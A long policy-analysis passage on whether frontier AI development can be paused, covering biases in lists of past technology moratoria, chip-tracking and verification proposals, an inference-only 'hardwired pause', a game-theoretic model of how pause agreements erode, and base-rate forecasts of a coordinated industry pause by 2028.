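The share of successes in this table is not a good estimate of the chance that a halt works, because the cases are not a random sample. They are all famous, most of them because something stopped. People have largely forgotten two calls that failed, one by an environmental group in the early 2000s for a moratorium on nanomaterials, and one by 111 organisations in 2012 for a moratorium on the commercial use of synthetic biology.

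The distortion can be large. Suppose campaigners have called for 100 halts and ten came about. If someone compiling a list has heard of eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, 47% of the listed cases (8 of 17) will be successes, although the true share is 10%.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that there is also an opposite bias, because technologies that nobody built leave little or no record and historians easily miss them. His examples include the 10-gigaton bombs that Edward Teller planned and the radiological "death dust" weapons that three countries abandoned. He also notes that most of the 31 to 38 states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. When a state holds back, he adds, people tend to assume afterwards that the technology would never have worked. He reports a longer list of about 160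 candidates, many of which still needed analysis.

Forgetting failed calls for a halt makes such calls look more successful than they are, while overlooking quiet decisions not to build something makes restraint look rarer than it is. These biases affect different figures, and nobody knows the size of either, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

The people who compile these lists are also looking for examples of restraint, as AI Impacts openly acknowledges. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for cases in which somebody may have resisted a valuable technology, partly by brainstorming and asking around, and then investigates the promising ones. By October 2023, its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained three cases that AI Impacts had investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines)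 and 11 others, ranging from fracking to airships, that it considered plausible but had not checked.

This method is fair for Grace's main purpose, which is to answer people who say that technology advances along an inevitable path. A few good counterexamples are enough for that, however she found them, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Her examples are also better evidence that technology can be slowed than that it can be stopped. For instance, she mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, which delayed one line of research for decades while the pharmaceutical industry as a whole kept growing.

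Some of the cases may have simpler explanations. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the short range of electric cars must have mattered at least as much. AI Impacts raises a broader doubt about the three cases it studied in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Limiting global warming through geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect that money. Because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits, AI Impacts cannot say whether the incentive people resisted was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

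Grace also makes an argument that does not depend on the list. If a machine would probably destroy whoever built it, she writes, building it is not tempting, and the world no more needs a treaty against it than a treaty against eating sand. But developers only ever decide whether to make the next model a little better than the last. Each improvement usually benefits them, and nobody knows which one would be disastrous.

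### How frontier AI compares

A halt to frontier AI development would have to bind perhaps a dozen companies, most of them in two countries. That is closer to the three nuclear powers of 1958 than to the thousands of clinics that could try to edit an embryo. But an agreement among the leaders may not restrain those who are catching up. France and China, which had the most to lose from a nuclear test ban, ignored it.

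AI training is much harder to see than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. AI Impacts points out that anyone who starts building a nuclear power station will soon attract attention, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Training is more like an underground nuclear test, which the negotiators of the 1963 test ban had to leave out. Model releases are easy to observe, which may be one reason governments have so far acted on releases.

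The largest difference is money. The biologists of 1974 had no product, the virologists relied on grants, and the three technology companies gave up a small part of their business. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business is frontier models, and investors have valued each company at more than a trillion dollars. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an online essay that draws on the history of nuclear power, argues that strict rules on AI will be harder to pass because a company can train and deploy a system within a year and may break even a few years later. Maas likewise observes that technologies were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop and produced nothing to sell along the way.

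Nuclear weapons had little commercial use, but the governments testing them believed that their survival might depend on these weapons. They still stopped testing for almost three years, with no inspectors. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that rivals can hold back from something they badly want, though it is also evidence that such restraint may not survive a political crisis.

Nobody has the power over AI developers that the NIH had over biologists, because private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for frontier training, and no American agency has to approve a run before it starts. If Congress created an agency with that authority, it might turn out to be stricter than intended. AI Impacts notes that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. It attributes much of the delay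 to vaccine trials to this asymmetry. It also says that safety oversight has made nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build in the United States.

Regulators of nuclear power and medical trials also had public support, much of it due to disasters such as Chernobyl and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The break-ins of 2026 could build similar support for regulating AI, though none of them has killed anyone. A taboo among scientists seems to work best early on. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI research is well past that early stage, and many thousands of people have built careers on it.

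These features tend to occur together, so five cases are too few to show which mattered most. The recombinant DNA moratorium had a small community of researchers, no commercial pressure and a powerful funder, and any one of these might have been enough on its own.

An AI halt might also need fuller compliance than any of these moratoria did. Most people would still say that the norm against heritable gene editing held, even though one scientist ignored it and three children were born as a result. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, as many supporters of a halt fear, one developer who continued in secret could defeat the purpose of the halt even if everyone else complied.

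## The claim that AI development cannot be stopped or controlled

A halt may seem impossible if one secret project could defeat it, and people have called it impossible since the first appeal for one. In 2023 Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the six-month pause "not plausibly implementable". In mid-2026, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* began from the view that the world "may have lost the power to stop AI's advance". That August, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* predicted that a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons "won't rein in AI either". In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible".

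People who say AI development cannot be stopped may mean that there is no way to stop it, that ways exist but would fail in practice because somebody would cheat or refuse to join, or that those with the power to stop it will never choose to.

The claim that there is no means of stopping AI development is false for any data centre whose location is known, because a government can cut off its electricity. The company pauses of 2026 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 also show that people can stop particular training runs and releases. Gomez and the Free Beacon probably mean that a broad halt would fail in practice. Whether it would depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating and how states behave. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD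 and Intel* (2026). This is a reason for choosing not to slow AI down, not evidence that he is unable to.

People who think a halt would fail usually rely on some mix of four premises: a rival state will not stop, nobody can detect evasion, better algorithms will make any limit on computing power obsolete, and the gains from AI are too large to give up.

### Slowing and steering

According to the Australian essay, the world "hasn't lost the power to govern" AI, so even a writer who doubts that anyone can stop AI may think that governments can shape it. The claim that nobody can slow or steer AI development is stronger and easier to refute, since any real delay or change of direction is a counterexample. American export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese developers, and OpenAI expected its new safeguards to make parts of its training require a fifth more computation.

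A limit can also slow development even if some developers evade it. Suppose that governments restrict training, and that the evaders can gather only a tenth of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If that power still doubles every six months, they reach any given size of training run about 20 months late. The delay would help someone who wants time to prepare for a model of that size, though it would not satisfy someone who wants no such model ever to exist.

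According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranks possible agreements between rival states by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. But he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little.

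A slowdown may be easier to accept than a halt, but not much easier to verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a state that wants high assurance about its rival's pace must be able to monitor the rival's training, which takes largely the same inspectors, chip records and monitored data centres as verifying a halt. His point applies less to rules that demand less certainty, such as making companies pay for the harm their models cause.

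### Whether a rival would stop

The Free Beacon's main evidence is the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The essay adds that American military protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building their own.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are weak evidence that treaties do not restrain the countries that join them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the first three never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty existed. Only North Korea joined and then announced that it was leaving. These cases do show that a treaty cannot bind a determined state that stays out or leaves, which is a serious problem if one such state could build a catastrophically dangerous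 AI. But if American protection persuaded allies not to build the bomb, then states will go without a powerful technology when they have a good enough reason, whether or not that reason comes from a treaty.

For AI, the premise is usually about China, and it is strongest against an American halt that China does not join. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

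But a state that won't stop alone may still stop if its rival does. The premise rules out a joint halt only if it means that China or the United States would refuse even if it could confirm that the other had stopped. Neither government has made an offer that would test this. Distrust is high. In June 2026 a centre at Fudan University pointed out, in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, that Anthropic had called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Inspection is meant for rivals who distrust each other, so the premise depends partly on whether inspection would work.

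### Counting chips

Treaty designers mostly want inspectors to count chips, because frontier training needs many of them and few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss is its only supplier of mirrors for them. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre and, if that failed, halt production altogether.

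Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on this supply chain. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. It would have prohibited training some models that were already public in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

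The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden site with 10,000 would need three days. But 16 chips would pass 10²² in about 18 days, so the limit is much better at preventing violations of the outright ban than of the approval rule.

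Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist. They also concede that it would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Because the institute has long argued for a halt, these concessions deserve more weight than its claim that the agreement would be sufficient.

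### Detecting evasion

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think governments could do the first two, at least technically, but finding hidden chips is the weak point.

Epoch AI has publicly identified the sites of only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large data centres. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Governments could use tax records, informants and intelligence agencies to locate many more of the chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who supports a pause, says in Nautilus' *There is Still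 Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such expensive equipment leaves "massive paper trails" because businesses want to deduct it from their taxes.

Finding "the vast majority" of chips, as Fithian puts it, may not be enough. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A census that found 99% of the world's chips would still miss about 200,000. The comparison is rough, because chips differ in power and nobody is likely to control all the missing ones. But it shows how complete the census would have to be.

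Satellites could detect the missing chips if they were all in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s consume. A cheat with 100,000 would have to spread them over at least ten sites and train one model across all of them, and researchers are getting better at this kind of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that clusters of a few thousand chips might be used together for a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres.

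Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways one country could check another's compliance. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner could record all the work done on them, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the record. If the record accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

They also favour limiting the connections between chips. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a model's answers to customers, but not the much larger streams of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Data centres could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anybody's code.

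Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is likely feasible even if states need it very soon, but that most of the methods they list first require years of research. Until then, inspectors would need more physical access to compensate for the missing technology. There is little sign that the research has since been completed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classifies cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as something that "requires R&D".

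Chip counts also miss some of what a treaty might restrict. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to code, work logs and internal messages. They could check compliance with limits on later training, or with a ban on letting AI do AI research unsupervised. This would need little new technology but much openness between rivals. If governments accept such intrusive inspection, the claim that nobody can detect evasion is therefore probably false at the current scale of frontier training. It becomes more plausible as cheating requires less computation.

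### Better algorithms

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. At the fast end, the same drop would take 13 or 14 months. A treaty could lower its limits to keep up, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection and increase the number of people able to cheat.

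Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As the scale needed for a violation shrinks, searching for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one such card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

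Any limit on computing power is therefore temporary while algorithms keep improving, but one that works for five years still has value. States could make it last longer by also restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would require this. Few people can yet advance the frontier, so inspectors might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But AI that can do the research itself would remove this advantage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that monitoring known chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centres.

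The claim that nobody can stop AI may therefore become true even if it is false now. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the best time to intervene is during training, because a model that takes 100,000 chips to train may need only a handful to run. A state that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest public models fit into about a terabyte. He considers the existence of such a model and past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He also doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in time.

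### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan for a general audience in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

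The plan relies on the fact that training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while using the model leaves them unchanged. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training requires. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also limit the chips to models that have passed safety standards. In one version, they would build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but they make little commercial sense while developers replace their models every few months, a problem that a pause would remove.

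Countries would have to find and register the existing training chips, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as the new chips arrived. The most vulnerable period is the beginning, when the old chips are still running and the methods for checking them are least mature. Fithian replies that only an enormous violation would be worth worrying about. To advance the frontier, a cheat would have to divert a large number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

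Reinforcement learning could create a loophole, because only part of it changes the model's weights. Inference-only chips could produce the model's many attempts at a task, and a much smaller hidden set of training chips could then adjust the weights. Chips that merely train badly would leave this loophole open, but chips that run only approved models would close most of it, because every adjustment produces a new, unapproved model.

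Eichengreen and his colleagues say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to train a given model fell threefold every year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, after ten years two chips could do what 100,000 do today. A pause would presumably slow that progress, since researchers could no longer run large experiments, but the progress would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last that long. A decade looks optimistic unless the plan also restricts research.

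The plan is a better answer to the premise that the gains are too large to forgo, because people would keep the AI they have and could continue to find new uses for it. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. When industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models would not slow the companies' growth much.

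Investors still have a lot to lose, because they have valued the leading companies on the expectation of much better models. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11%. Governments would probably find it hardest to give up an advantage over a rival. Much of the appeal of that advantage is defensive, and that part shrinks if the rival stops too. Governments would still be tempted to get ahead in secret, and even a well-designed agreement may become less able to prevent this over time.

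### The agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, identifies a difficulty that arises even if nobody cheats at first. Gan models two countries that agree to pause when the leader is six months ahead. Both stop making their AI more capable, so the gap stays the same. But they keep installing chips, so if the follower later cheats, it will catch up sooner than it could have at the start.

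A cheating follower closes the gap in two ways. It does its own research at a speed *a*, and it picks up ideas from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If *a* stays constant, the time to catch up is

*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must close the rest of the gap through its own research. In Gan's example, a country six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But as installed computing power grows, *a* increases and *T* gets shorter. In the full calculation, Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. The catch-up time then falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later, although neither country has broken the agreement.

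The catch-up time is also the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. Gan combines it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. A country whose cheating comes to light within the window gets 1, because the other restarts and both race. If inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay as long as

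3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring that the agreement needs.

Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That much monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

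| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring to deter cheating | What each country still gains over racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 (racing is better) |

The date depends on inputs that Gan invented. He calls the whole example illustrative and says no evidence guides his values for survival and control. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worth keeping until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth starting. If computing power doubles every three months, the date is month 10.9. Countries closer to each other in AI development have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost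 of monitoring those two countries could never sustain a pause.

Even while the agreement holds, this deterrence is weak. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month. Each country would lose 5.2 from inspections at that level, more than three times what it gains by pausing. People who fear that one successful breakout could end in catastrophe will want that higher standard, but in this example neither country would accept it.

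The model may be too pessimistic because Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

### What the clock means for Plan A

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario for avoiding a race to superintelligence. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group wanted the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. In Gan's description, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and AI is trained only in audited data centres.

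A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Gan did not simulate Plan A itself, so his result does not show that the plan would collapse in its second year. His pause begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. Starting later may make a pause harder to maintain. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more advanced AI is when development stops, the less time a cheat needs to reach dangerous capabilities, because the permitted models can help with the work.

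Inspections that are good enough in 2035 may not be in 2037. Plan A would need monitoring that becomes cheaper or faster as the pause goes on, or a way to stop growth in the computing power available to a cheat. Gan also suggests committing both countries to the same amount of verified safety research. That makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and it extends his example from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

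In Gan's argument, catch-up times shrink because the stock of chips available for secret training keeps growing. A hardwired pause would reduce that stock. If factories switched to making only inference-only chips and countries retired the old ones, catch-up times could stay the same or lengthen. Better algorithms would still push them down, since they let a cheat do more with the chips it has. A long pause therefore probably needs limits on both chips and research, which is more than most governments have discussed.

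A shorter pause avoids part of the problem. If the pause is due to end before anyone cheating could catch up, the leader will restart in time even if it never discovers the cheating. The AI Futures Project recommends this kind of pause for the United States in the near term, until better rules allow training to resume.

Negotiators would also have to decide when a pause ends. Finke, whose paper appeared at a workshop in July 2026, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a state that wants to leave early. He proposes a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse.

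Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the other signatories would have time to react if an outsider started building one. His five-year term has the same weakness as Plan A, because in Gan's example a fixed standard of inspection would not stay adequate that long. A fixed end date also gives companies a reason to spend the last months preparing to race. But without a credible way to withdraw, a state that changed its mind would be more likely to cheat, or might never sign.

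### From "has not" to "cannot"

Since 2023 no state is known to have stopped a frontier training run. This is almost no evidence that states can't, though it is much better evidence about whether they wanted to. Suppose someone starts by giving a 50% chance to the claim that a government-ordered halt is impossible. If it is impossible, there was no chance of seeing one by now. If it is possible but governments are reluctant, there was perhaps a 95% chance of seeing none. After three and a half years without a halt, the person should raise the 50% only to about 51%.

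Nobody has yet made a serious attempt to halt AI development. Serious attempts that failed would be much better evidence that halts fail in practice, for example if two governments agreed to stop, admitted inspectors and then discovered a secret project that the inspectors had missed.

A workable design is little evidence that anyone will adopt it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. Holliday told Nautilus that the researchers had studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. He thinks the hardest part may be political willingness. The designs show that a halt might work if both governments wanted it, which answers the claim that it could never work but not the claim that it will never happen.

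The belief that AI development can't be stopped can also make it harder to stop. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because he thought others would build it even if he didn't. He may have had other reasons, and one more company does not make a race inevitable. But if the head of every leading laboratory reasons this way, each keeps the race going because they expect the others to continue.

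Governments can fall into the same pattern. An official who thinks nobody could verify a halt has no reason to fund verification research, and without that research the official will turn out to be right. In Gan's model, both countries racing remains a stable outcome even in months when a pause would leave both better off. If each expects the other to race, both will race, and observers will see the same thing they would have seen if a pause had been impossible.

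## How to estimate the chance of a halt

Forecasters need to give a probability to show how unlikely they think a halt is, since even a very unlikely halt is possible. The estimates below use the example of a coordinated pause of at least three months before the end of 2028. Their inputs are illustrative unless attributed to a named source, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

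### Writing the question

A usable version of the question would resolve Yes if at least two separately owned developers, because of an agreement between them, stop all their large training runs for the same 90 consecutive days, ending by 31 December 2028. Both must be among the ten developers whose models score highest on a public index named in the question. A pretraining or RL run is large if it uses more than a tenth of the computation in the developer's largest completed run. An agreement counts if both developers signed it, or if each publicly made its own stop conditional on the other's.

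| Hard case | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals agree to hold back finished models for four months and keep training | No | This is a release delay |
| Two rivals agree to stop their large runs for 100 days and continue small experiments | Yes | The experiments fall below the stated size |
| Two rivals stop all large runs from March to June, each for its own reasons | No | They have no agreement |
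| Two rivals agree to stop for 100 days each, but the stops overlap for only 60 | No | The overlap is shorter than 90 days |
| Two rivals sign an agreement because the White House pressed them to | Yes | They still agreed |
| Congress forbids large runs and every developer obeys | No | This is a government-ordered halt |
| Two rivals agree to start their next large runs 100 days late | Yes, if they have no other large run under way and outside evaluators saw the original dates | Otherwise nothing need have changed |

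The last case matters because people already describe the same postponement differently. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called Anthropic's postponement of pretraining a delay. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the same passage of Amodei's essay under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

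Someone also has to confirm that training stopped. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do this, although their access still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. More companies may soon have someone who could confirm a pause. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The question could therefore require confirmation from an auditor or evaluator at each company. If two companies paused under a secret pact, perhaps to avoid an antitrust suit, the question would resolve No even though they had paused. A forecaster has to allow for this because forecasts are scored on how the question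 resolves.

### The base rate

There has never been a coordinated pause, so dividing past events by years gives a base rate of zero, which is too confident. The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has happened *S* times in *N* trials a chance of (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2) at the next trial. But in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Sevilla and Erdil show that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next decade when each trial is a decade, and 48% when each trial is a year.

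Their solution is to treat time as continuous. Suppose coordinated pauses arrive at an unknown average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(*a*−1), where a smaller *a* puts more weight on very low rates. After *t* years without a pause, the weight becomes λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−λ*t*). Averaging the chance of no pause in the next *T* years over these weights gives

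∫ λ^(*a*−1) e^(−λ(*t*+*T*)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(*a*−1) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = (*t*/(*t* + *T*))^*a*

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The chance of at least one pause is therefore

1 − (*t*/(*t* + *T*))^*a*

Sevilla and Erdil recommend *a* = 1 for something that has never happened. Setting *a* to 0 gives an absurd zero chance after any period without an event, though it is more neutral in one sense, because the weights are the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between the two.

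The Future of Life Institute published its letter about 3.7 years before December 2026. With *t* = 3.7 and *T* = 2, the chance of a coordinated pause is about 35% for *a* = 1 and 19% for *a* = 0.5. A 90-day pause would have to begin by early October 2028, which leaves about 22 months and lowers the 35% to 33%. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, the estimates fall to about 3% and 1%. If the count starts on 12 September 2026, when Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace the frontier, they rise to 90% and 68%.

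The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting date. Counting from 1956 treats decades in which no developer had any reason to pause as evidence that developers don't pause. Counting from 2023 avoids this problem, but it means starting at the moment when interest in a pause suddenly rose. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives poor guidance when the wait is likely to be long and the record is still short, which describes this case well.

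Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task, deals with this problem by having the forecaster state how likely success was in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule implicitly sets that chance at 50%, which is why it usually overestimates the chance of events without precedent, as *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out. In the simplest version of Davidson's method, if the first-year chance was 1 in *X* and *t* years have passed without success, the chance of success over the next *T* years is *T*/(*X* + *t* + *T* − 1). The table applies both methods to the next two years.

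| Count starts | Simple formula, *a* = 1 | Simple formula, *a* = 0.5 | First-year chance of 1 in 10 | First-year chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 90% | 68% | 18% | 2.0% |
| March 2023 | 35% | 19% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 1956 | 3% | 1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Davidson concludes that the starting date matters little once the first-year chance is fixed. This holds in the last column but less so in the second-to-last. He also finds that a high first-year chance with a late start can raise an estimate a lot. The disagreement between 35% and 3% is therefore largely about how likely a pause was to begin with, which the historical record cannot settle.

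A forecaster should also allow for the possibility that a coordinated pause will never happen. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives an example of someone who starts with a 20% belief that human-level AI is impossible and otherwise relies on Laplace's rule. By 2020, after decades of failure, that belief has risen above 90%. The effect is smaller for a pause because the record is shorter. After four years without a pause, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 29% chance of one in the next two years. If the forecaster had started with a 20% belief that a pause would never happen, that belief would now be 56%, and the chance of a pause in the next two years would be 13%.

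A probability between 2% and 15% seems a reasonable starting point, though this range is a judgement and other forecasters could defend a wider one. Moratoria on other technologies don't narrow it much because they are a very biased sample.

### Estimating each route

A second method is to list the ways a pause could happen. Companies could make a pact themselves, the White House could broker one, or companies could sign one as part of a deal between the United States and China. On each route, someone with enough influence must propose a joint stop, two leading rivals must sign, and there must be proof that the stop reached 90 days by the deadline.

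All three routes become more likely after a disaster, so the forecaster should estimate their chances separately for futures with and without a serious AI incident. Suppose there is a 30% chance that by mid-2028 an AI system kills many people or causes many billions of dollars in damage. Some people would put the chance far higher. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. The magazine calls the idea of a government falling that soon an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

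The figures below are estimates a forecaster might have made on 29 November 2026. Each percentage applies only if the steps to its left have happened.

| Route | Serious incident? | Proposal | Two rivals sign | Lasts 90 days, with proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own pact | Yes | 60% | 15% | 45% | 4.1% |
| Companies' own pact | No | 40% | 6% | 45% | 1.1% |
| White House brokers a pact | Yes | 25% | 70% | 50% | 8.8% |
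| White House brokers a pact | No | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Pact under a US–China deal | Yes | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Pact under a US–China deal | No | 8% | 10% | 50% | 0.4% |

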